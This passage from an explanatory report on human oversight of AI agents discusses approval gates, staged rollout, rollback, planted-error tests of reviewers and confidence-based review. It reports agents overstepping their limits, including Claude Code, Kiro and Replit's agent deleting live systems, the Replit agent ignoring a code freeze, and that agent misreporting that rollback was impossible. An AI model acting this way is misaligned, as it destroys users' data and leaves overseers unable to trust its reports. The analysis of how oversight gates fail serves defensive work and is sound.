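Nolan describes an accident that such a list might have prevented. Engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation couldn't tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to remove. It deleted the live network, services and database, which held years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, and blamed the decision to let the agent make and execute changes from start to finish. Reviewing the code might not have revealed a fault in the laptop's setup, but a preview would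 probably have listed the live database for deletion. A team can set the pipeline to stop automatically whenever a preview lists a live database for deletion, so nobody has to read every preview.

In a *staged rollout*, the new version first goes to a small share of customers or servers, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. AWS's *Employ safe deployment strategies* recommends this to limit the effect of any defect. AWS's *Deploy changes with automation* adds automatic rollback, so developers no longer have to watch each release. It also warns against releasing the next change without *bake time*, a wait that gives problems time to appear.

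Staged rollout can replace an approval gate for faults that are frequent and produce errors, but tests or a person have to find faults that are rare or silent. Suppose an online shop takes 10,000 orders an hour and gives the new version to 1% of customers for an hour, or 100 orders. A fault that breaks one order in five would spoil about 20 of them, and the software would roll the change back. A full release would have spoiled 2,000 in the same hour. But if the fault breaks only one order in 200, there is a 61% chance that none of the 100 orders fails, and the rollout would continue. It might also continue if the new version charged the wrong amount for delivery, because that fault might produce no error message.

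### What change boards achieved

Long before AI agents, many companies required approval from a *change advisory board*, a group outside the development team that decides which changes may go live. In its 2019 survey, DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, found no evidence that more formal, external review was associated with fewer failed changes, but it did find that such review slowed delivery. When approval is slow, teams release larger batches less often, and DORA's data supported the idea that larger batches fail more.

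DORA recommends that another developer review each change while the work is under way, with automated tests in support and extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. It objects to approval boards because people far removed from a change may not understand its effects. It also warns that companies often respond to failures by adding approvals, which makes batches of changes even larger.

The UK's financial regulator, the FCA, raised similar doubts in *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), which examined more than a million changes that financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected nothing all year. About 3.8% of major changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes, which works out to about 1.4% for the non-major ones. The FCA suggests that many boards coordinate changes more than they check their quality.

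The boards may have been useful despite these figures. Firms classify a change as major because it is risky, and participants in the FCA's workshops blamed the failures on complexity. Without a board, even more of these changes might have failed. A high approval rate may also reflect good preparation, since a team that expects hard questions has a reason to fix problems before the meeting.

As with permission prompts, the approval rate alone doesn't show how many bad changes a board catches. Suppose a board rejects 10% of major changes, and 3.8% of those it approves fail. The board caught about three-quarters of the bad changes if all those it rejected would have failed, but only a tenth if it rejected changes at random. A board that never rejects anything can help only by improving changes before or during its review.

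Both sources also rely on correlations, and some of the FCA's conflict with DORA's. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had fewer incidents. Firms that made heavy use of DevOps, which combines development and operations teams and usually speeds up releases, had slightly more failures, although the sample was too small to be conclusive. Like DORA, the FCA found that smaller, more frequent releases went with fewer failures, but firms that release often also tend to have newer technology, which could explain part of the difference.

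All this evidence comes from software that people wrote. A programmer in 2019 normally understood their own change before a reviewer saw it, but if an agent writes the change and the engineer hasn't read it, the reviewer is the first person to think about it. That strengthens the case for a review by someone who knows the system, though a distant board would be no better informed than before.

The FCA's failure rates also help show how staged rollout affects the need for approval. Suppose a review costs $50 and catches 39% of faults, as people did in the coding experiment described earlier, and a fault that reaches every customer costs $20,000. Under the earlier formula for a single gate, review is worthwhile if more than 0.64% of changes are faulty. At the FCA's rates, both major and ordinary changes would exceed that threshold.

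If a staged rollout detects 80% of faults while they affect few customers and cost $200 each, the average cost of a fault falls to $4,160 and the threshold rises to 3.1%. Review is worthwhile for major changes, at 3.8%, but not for the rest, at 1.4%. The dollar amounts are invented, and a reviewer who concentrated on silent faults would be worth more than this calculation implies. Still, a team with good automatic rollback can reserve its reviewers for riskier changes.

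### Amazon's disputed incidents

People often cite two sets of incidents at Amazon to argue for more human approval of AI-assisted changes, but Amazon disputes much of what the press reported.

In December 2025, part of AWS went down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without oversight, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro had an operator's permissions, and no rule required a second person to review its changes.

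Amazon called the cause user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual action. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also denied the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage.

The two accounts differ mainly on whether Kiro or an engineer was to blame. Both describe access that was too broad, and narrower permissions would have helped in either case. Amazon says it introduced mandatory peer review for production access afterwards.

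The outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026 were much larger. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four high-severity incidents in one week, including six hours when customers could not check out or see prices. According to the Financial Times, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss the incidents.

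Amazon responded that the incidents were unrelated and that none involved AI-written code. It said that only one involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed incorrect advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reports how many orders Amazon lost in two of the outages. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to this outage, so it may be the incident involving the wiki. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

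If those figures are right, the change made without approval caused more than 50 times as many lost orders as the one linked to AI. We can't tell whether a reviewer would have caught the fault. But engineers were able to skip approval on a critical system, so enforcing the existing rule would be a better first step than adding another.

Amazon's next step is also disputed. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false, and told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need this sign-off. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* nevertheless presents the extra senior reviews as fact, so later commentary like this shouldn't count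 as confirmation.

The documents reported by NDTV describe a different rule. For 90 days, engineers working on about 335 critical systems would need two people to review each change, as well as formal documentation and automated checks. Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell called this "controlled friction". The rule could be consistent with Amazon's denial, because it depends on which system an engineer changes, not on whether they used AI.

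Requiring approval for changes to critical systems is also better than requiring it for AI-written code, because it covers changes that engineers write themselves after following bad AI advice, as apparently happened in the wiki case.

### Twice as many changes and less review

Rules about who reviews what depend on how much reviewers can read. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

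Developers with at least three active months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI use probably didn't cause all of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, allowed for changes that affected everyone, and estimated that AI use increased output about 1.5-fold. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase didn't come just from cutting old work into smaller pieces.

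The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table converts these percentages into approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests the company originally handled.

| | Before | April 2026 |
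|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and left a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, and the number approved without comment nearly tripled. Some of the uncommented approvals may have been rubber-stamping.

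The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (*reverts*) fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a repair than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These results are encouraging, but the researchers estimated that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer had risen by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. That increase matters because customers are affected by the number of faulty changes, whatever their share of the total.

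He and colleagues conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality. The evidence supports no stronger conclusion, because they had no data on outages or undiscovered defects, and the company began approving some changes automatically only late in the study. The result therefore doesn't show that human review was unnecessary. Automated review may have caught the faults that people used to catch, people may have kept reviewing the changes that needed it most, or some faults may not have surfaced yet.

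Changes that did get a proper review took longer to finish. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first edit to completion. That threshold peaked at 114 hours in 2025 and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company recovered its overall speed mainly by sending fewer changes through this kind of review.

At this volume, requiring senior engineers to approve junior engineers' changes would take up much of their time. In a team of eight junior and two senior engineers who each write 44 pull requests a month, each senior engineer would have to approve about 176. At 20 minutes each, that takes 59 hours, more than a third of a working month. It would also be hard to limit the rule to AI-assisted changes. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, and 36 of the 113 developers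 with no recorded use of its AI tools had at least one pull request with that label.

Review has also become less common in some open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. For the contributors who relied most on automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

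*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers with little ownership of a project's code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Their changes may have been simpler. If they weren't, projects were giving less scrutiny to changes from people who probably didn't know the code as well.

### Which rollbacks work

A team can rely on rollback instead of approval only if rollback restores what the change damaged. The Replit case, in which an agent deleted a live database, shows why a team should check this in advance.

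Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent in July 2025. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the instruction didn't remove the agent's access to the database, and Lemkin hadn't realised that the development version shared that database with the live app.

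The agent then reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rollback was impossible. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). Someone who believed the agent might have given up or started rebuilding the records, so a team needs recovery instructions that don't depend on the agent that caused the damage.

Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and keeping the agent out of live data by default. It also improved its restore features, but they still have limits.

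| What went wrong | What rollback can do | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty program | Reinstall the previous version | Wrong records the faulty version created |
| New data format | Reinstall the previous version, if it can read the new records | Records the old version cannot read |
| Deleted data | Restore a backup, if one exists | A gap where newer records used to be |
| Leaked password or key | Remove it from the current code | Copies that outsiders can still use |

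Replit's current documentation shows how much the second column can depend on settings. Rolling back the code and the development database never changes the live database, which has a separate restore function. By default, that function can return the database to any second in the past seven days, but users can shorten the period to six hours or turn the function off. A restore replaces all the live data, and the user can't get the newer data back afterwards. If an agent deletes some customer records at 10:00 and the team restores the 09:59 version at 16:00, the team also loses six hours of new orders. Replit lets users look at the earlier data first, so they may be able to copy back only the missing records.

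Changing the format of data, including a database's structure (its *schema*), can make an ordinary rollback fail. Suppose a program stores orders as XML and a new version stores them as JSON. If the team reinstalls the old version, that version can't read the orders saved as JSON. AWS describes a two-phase solution. First, the team gives every server a version that can read both formats but still writes XML. Then the servers begin writing JSON. If the second phase goes wrong, the team returns to the first-phase version, which can read both formats. This doesn't help when a schema change deletes a column, because reinstalling an earlier version doesn't restore the deleted data.

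A team should also practise rolling back. AWS's *Ensure backwards compatibility for data store and schema changes* recommends a test in which the team installs the new version on some servers, then on all of them, and then rolls it back. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2022), the developers of Amazon's DynamoDB do something similar before every deployment, because a rolled-back system may differ from the original.

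Software can identify many risky format changes. In the talk *Escaping Version Skew*, OpenAI engineer Ostrow (2026) argues that tracking them by hand is too much work for any engineer, and presents a tool that moves this responsibility from developers to the system. An automated check could send incompatible changes to a person for approval and let the others through.

When a password leaks, the team has to cancel it and issue a new one. Rolling back the code doesn't solve the problem, because anyone who copied the password still has it and it usually remains in the project's history. Scanning for passwords before the code leaves the developer's computer is therefore much more useful than a review after publication.

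### Placing approval for three changes

The table applies this to three hypothetical changes at the online shop. An agent prepares all of them.

| | Text fix | Configuration change | Database deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Correct a spelling mistake on a help page | Let checkout wait 20 seconds for the payment company instead of 2 | Delete accounts unused for seven years |
| Automatic checks | Only wording has changed, with no new numbers or links | The value is within an allowed range | A backup restores correctly, and the number of accounts matches the approved number |
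| Human approval | None | An engineer who knows the checkout system | The person responsible for customer data approves the rule, then the exact command |
| Rollout | Everyone at once | 1% of servers, then 10%, then all | Hide the accounts for 30 days, then delete them in batches |
| Way back | Restore the old text | Restore the old value automatically | Unhide the accounts, or use the backup after deletion |

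The text fix needs no approval because a mistake would do little harm and be easy to reverse. The automatic check still matters because changing a refund period from 30 days to 14 is also a text edit. An edit to a price, a deadline or a legal condition should go to a person.

The configuration change looks just as small, and a staged rollout might not reveal the danger. Suppose each server can handle 100 checkouts at once. If the payment company stops responding, each checkout takes up one of those places until its wait runs out. A server can then clear 50 checkouts a second with a 2-second wait but only five with a 20-second wait, and the shop may become unusable. A trial on 1% of servers would look fine if the payment company was working normally during it. An engineer who knows the system should therefore approve the value before the staged rollout, which can catch other problems.

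The deletion needs approval twice because two different mistakes are possible. One is that the rule may be wrong. If the agent defines "unused" as seven years without logging in, the list will include customers who order by phone. The approver should see a random sample of the accounts as well as the rule. If 10% of the listed accounts belong to phone customers, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one.

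The command may also fail to match the rule, so the second approval comes just before the accounts are permanently deleted. The approver should see the command, the database and the number of accounts. The agent should not have permission to delete anything. A separate program should run the approved command and stop if the number has changed, for example from 4,200 accounts to 42,000.

Hiding the accounts first lets customers reveal a mistake that both approvals missed. Someone who can't log in during those 30 days will probably complain, and the shop can restore the account in minutes.

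## Testing a checkpoint and moving it

Nobody yet knows whether the engineer who approves configuration changes at the online shop would notice a dangerous value. To find out, the shop has to compare the engineer's decisions with the right answers, which an ordinary approval log doesn't contain.

### Measuring a gate

Five measures describe how well a gate works and what it costs.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
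|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Items rejected ÷ items reviewed | The rejected items may have been fine |
| Detection rate | Planted errors caught ÷ planted errors shown | Real errors may be harder to spot |
| Escaped errors | Errors found after approval, per 1,000 approved items | Some errors never come to light |
| Time per decision | Minutes spent examining each item | A slow reviewer may be distracted, and a fast one may be an expert |
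| Waiting time | Hours between the request and the start of the review | A prompt reviewer may still be careless |

Teams should record the wait before a review starts separately from the time the review takes, because the two delays have different remedies. AutoResearchClaw's *Human-in-the-Loop Co-Pilot Guide* gives the example of a research pipeline that stops at 18:42 for someone to review its hypotheses, after the researcher has gone home. If the researcher starts reading at 9:00 the next morning and decides in ten minutes, the pipeline has waited more than 14 hours. A shorter summary would save a few minutes at most, while a second approver in another time zone could eliminate most of the overnight wait.

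IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and a short response time may indicate fatigue or *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. An extremely short time can show that the reviewer didn't read the work, since nobody can read a 2,000-word article in 20 seconds. A long time is much weaker evidence that the review was effective, because people can spend ten minutes on checks that would never reveal the error.

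The rejection rate is even less informative. Suppose two reviewers check the same 1,000 items, 20 of which are faulty, and each approves 97%.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Items approved | 970 | 970 |
| Items rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Faulty items caught | 18 | 2 |
| Good items rejected | 12 | 28 |
| Faulty items approved | 2 | 18 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 10% |

Reviewers A and B have identical approval rates, but B lets through nine times as many errors. B caught two faulty items, and someone who rejected 30 items at random would catch at least that many 12% of the time, so B's result is weak evidence of skill. Setting a rejection target wouldn't help, because B could reach 5% by rejecting another 20 good items.

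### Planting errors

A team can measure a reviewer's detection rate directly by adding errors to ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer catches. Good candidates are past mistakes, such as a missing scaling factor, an invented quotation or a billing program that ignores refunds. The errors should appear at unpredictable times, including late in a session, when the reviewer may be paying less attention.

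A planted error must do no harm if the reviewer approves it. For a command, the team can change only the text on the approval screen and never run the altered command, as in Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers. For an article, the publishing system should block publication until someone has restored the original. The team should list every planted error before the test starts so nobody forgets one.

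Planted errors also need to be rare. If one item in five contains a planted error, reviewers will probably look harder than they normally do. A team that plants errors in 2% of its 200 weekly items plants four a week and needs five weeks to reach 20. If the reviewer catches 16 of those 20, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. If the reviewer catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. Twenty errors are enough to tell reviewer A from reviewer B, but not to compare two fairly good reviewers. The team should also count each type of error separately, because a reviewer who catches every wrong date but no false assumptions can still have a respectable overall detection rate.

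The detection rate gives an estimate of the errors that have escaped. If a reviewer has caught *k* real errors and has a detection rate of *d*, the number missed is about

k × (1 − d) / d.

The estimated number of real errors a reviewer missed is the number they found, times the share of planted errors they missed, divided by the share they caught. For reviewer A this is 18 × 0.1/0.9, or 2, and for reviewer B it is 2 × 0.9/0.1, or 18. The estimate will be too low if real errors are harder to find than planted ones.

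Having two people check the same work independently gives another estimate, and it doesn't require planting errors. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and eight are the same. The second person found two-thirds of the first person's errors, so their 10 are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 15. Together they found 14, leaving about one. This method also underestimates the total if both people tend to miss the same difficult errors.

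A reviewer with a poor detection rate may need more time, better access to the sources or more knowledge of the subject. The team should change one of these and test again before concluding that human review can't work at that checkpoint.

### Gates that depend on the agent's confidence

Some systems decide during a run whether a person needs to review the work. SmartPause, the AutoResearchClaw mechanism that pauses when the system is uncertain, also takes into account the estimated quality of a stage's output, the stage's importance, and how often the researcher has rejected its output. According to the guide, later runs automatically approve stages that the researcher has always approved, and the system adapts after five or more runs.

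Five approvals in a row are very little evidence that a gate can be removed. If a stage goes wrong in 10% of runs, even a perfect reviewer has a 59% chance of seeing five good results in a row. A reviewer who approves everything without checking will always produce five approvals, so a rule that removes the gate after five will remove it however often the stage fails. Nobody then reviews that stage, so the system has no new rejections to learn from.

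Random checks would correct this, but slowly. Suppose 10% of runs contained an error, the pipeline still stopped at that stage in one run out of ten, and the reviewer caught 80% of the errors in those runs. The reviewer would then need 125 runs on average to catch the first error. It would be safer to relax a gate only after the reviewer had caught planted errors there.

Liu and colleagues tested SmartPause only as part of the CoPilot mode, so CoPilot's higher scores don't show that SmartPause stops at the right moments.

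*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether an agent's confidence can be used to decide what humans review. It tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence as a percentage. Under the proposed arrangement, a clinician would review only verdicts below a chosen confidence level.

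Let *c* be the share of verdicts accepted without review, *a* the share of those that are right, and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

The researchers chose a confidence threshold for each system on half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed if the results statistically supported a reliability of at least 76%. Without human review, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 passed with human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 passed with 29.6%.

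Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better predicted its mistakes. The published figures imply that about 84% of its unreviewed verdicts were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. If cases had been chosen at random, either system would have needed nearly half of them reviewed, so even GPT-5.4's confidence was useful.

Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, yet Qwen's threshold sent 61.9% of cases to review while MiniMax's sent 33.9%. The exact size of this gap is less reliable, because a system that uses only a few confidence levels may have no threshold close to the target.

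A bigger limitation is that no clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right. GPT-5.4 would fail the test if that share fell below 80.5%, and Sonnet 5 if it fell below 67.7%. Suppose clinicians left every correct verdict alone but caught only 39% of the wrong ones, the same share of silent defects that people caught in the coding experiment described earlier. A rough calculation from the published accuracy figures suggests that both systems would then narrowly fail.

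Relying on confidence also misses cases where an agent is confident but wrong. With Sonnet 5's threshold, 704 of every 1,000 verdicts would go unreviewed, and about 114 of those would be wrong. A higher threshold would catch some of them, but no threshold can separate verdicts that all have 100% confidence. The Gemini models gave 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases. Even in the half of cases where Gemini 3.1 Pro was most confident, about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong.

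Long runs may give even less warning, since an agent or tool flagged a problem in only 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. Low confidence is a good reason to add a stop, but human approval before an irreversible step is worth keeping even when confidence is high.

### Removing, adding or moving a gate

A team can treat any change to its gates as an experiment:

1. Write down which errors the gate should catch and what each would cost if it escaped.
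2. Measure the current gate, using planted errors.
3. Choose one change, based on the results.
4. Before the trial, decide how long it will last, what result would reverse the change, and who has the authority to reverse it.
5. Run the trial, with someone checking the work that no longer passes through the gate.
6. Keep or reverse the change, and test again when the agent's model, tools or type of work changes.

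The measurements suggest what to try in the third step.

| What the team finds | What to try |
|---|---|
| Errors are rare, cheap and easy to undo | Remove the gate |
| Errors are costly and the reviewer misses most of them | Improve the review, add an automatic check or restrict the agent's access |
| Escaped errors keep starting at the same step | Add a gate where evidence of them first appears |
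| The reviewer catches errors, but too much work needs repeating | Move the gate earlier |
| Decisions are good but waiting times are long | Keep the gate and add another approver |

Suppose the online shop still has someone approve every text fix on its help pages. Each approval costs $10, an error costs $500 on average, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. By the earlier formula for a single gate, approval is worthwhile if more than 10/(0.8 × 500), or 2.5%, of the fixes are faulty.

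The shop removes the gate for 200 fixes and has two people carefully check each one after publication. It will restore the gate if they find two or more faulty fixes. If 2.5% of fixes are faulty, the trial has only a 4% chance of wrongly supporting removal. If 0.2% are faulty, it has a 94% chance of correctly supporting removal. The trial is less useful between those rates. If 1% are faulty, the gate isn't worth keeping, but the shop has a 60% chance of restoring it. A larger trial would reduce that risk.

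Some errors should end the trial immediately. If a supposed spelling correction changes a price or a refund deadline, the shop should restore the gate that day and find out why the automatic check missed it.

If the shop then improves the automatic check, it needs to test the new version on a new set of fixes. Chatrath and colleagues likewise test their confidence thresholds on new cases, because a threshold that fits old cases may not work on new ones. Across a range of reliability targets, only 46% of their thresholds passed on new cases when they aimed exactly at the target. When they aimed five percentage points higher, 95% passed.

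A live trial is unsuitable for a gate before an irreversible step, because a single failure could cause the loss the gate is meant to prevent. The shop can test its approval of account deletions on a copy of the database, after adding some accounts that should not be deleted to the list. It should keep the real gate unless it can make deletion reversible or stop letting the agent do it.

When moving a gate, the team should run the old and new ones together for a while. In the market dataset example, researchers might want to review the trial of the detector instead of the finished paper. They could plant errors in several practice runs and record the gate at which reviewers catch each one. Reviewers should catch a faulty formula at the earlier gate, when there is much less work to redo, but they can't check a claim there if it first appears in the paper. The researchers would therefore keep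 the later gate for the claims and stop using it to check the detector.

New gates need a trial too, or they will accumulate after every accident. A team might agree to remove a new gate after three months unless its reviewer has caught planted errors that would have passed every other check.

Software can also restore a gate automatically. In IMDA's account of CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, a developer can permanently approve a type of command, such as one that downloads documentation, for a project. If a later command looks similar but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again. This protects against a change in the agent's behaviour only if the monitoring software detects the change.

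### What rules require of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category based mainly on what a system does. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the people overseeing such a system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse its decisions.

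These requirements don't apply yet. An amendment has delayed most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, which contains Article 14 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). For stand-alone systems, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the National Law Review, these systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Other parts of the Act will not take effect until 2028 (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

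An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore normally come under Article 14 from December 2027. Most pipelines that write research papers or news articles would not, although publishers must already follow the labelling rules in Article 50.

Singapore's framework covers a wider range of agents but is guidance rather than law. The government launched it in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA updated it in May. It recommends human approval at four kinds of point:

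- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- limits set by the user, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The list is a sensible starting point, but following it literally could produce many approval requests, since some agents send messages all day. IMDA also recommends short requests that make the risk clear, and suggests that approvers could give written reasons for high-risk decisions. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should refuse it by default.

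A company might try to demonstrate compliance with a log of approvals for every item. The log would show that someone could have refused, but not that they would have noticed a reason to. It might not even show that a person was involved, because AutoResearchClaw lets another AI system approve its gates. Such a log is unlikely to satisfy Article 14 by itself if the reviewers catch few errors, because the article requires effective oversight.

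It is uncertain how authorities will judge effectiveness. Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, so a company with poor results could argue that it gave reviewers the information, training and authority they needed. Mitchell and colleagues note that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision. The company's argument would be weaker if its reviewers had two minutes for work that takes twenty, or if its own tests had already shown that they missed most errors.

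IMDA goes beyond logging and recommends regular audits of whether oversight works. It suggests checking override rates and response times, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ from everyone else's. But a company could do all three and still have a detection rate of 10%. Reviewers A and B would have the same override rate, and if most of the team resembled B, comparing decisions would single out A as the outlier.

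Planted-error results would make the record much stronger, especially if it also included the version each reviewer saw, the evidence they had and the changes the company made after a poor result. But the record could be used as evidence against the company if it learned that its reviewers caught only 10% of dangerous changes and did nothing.
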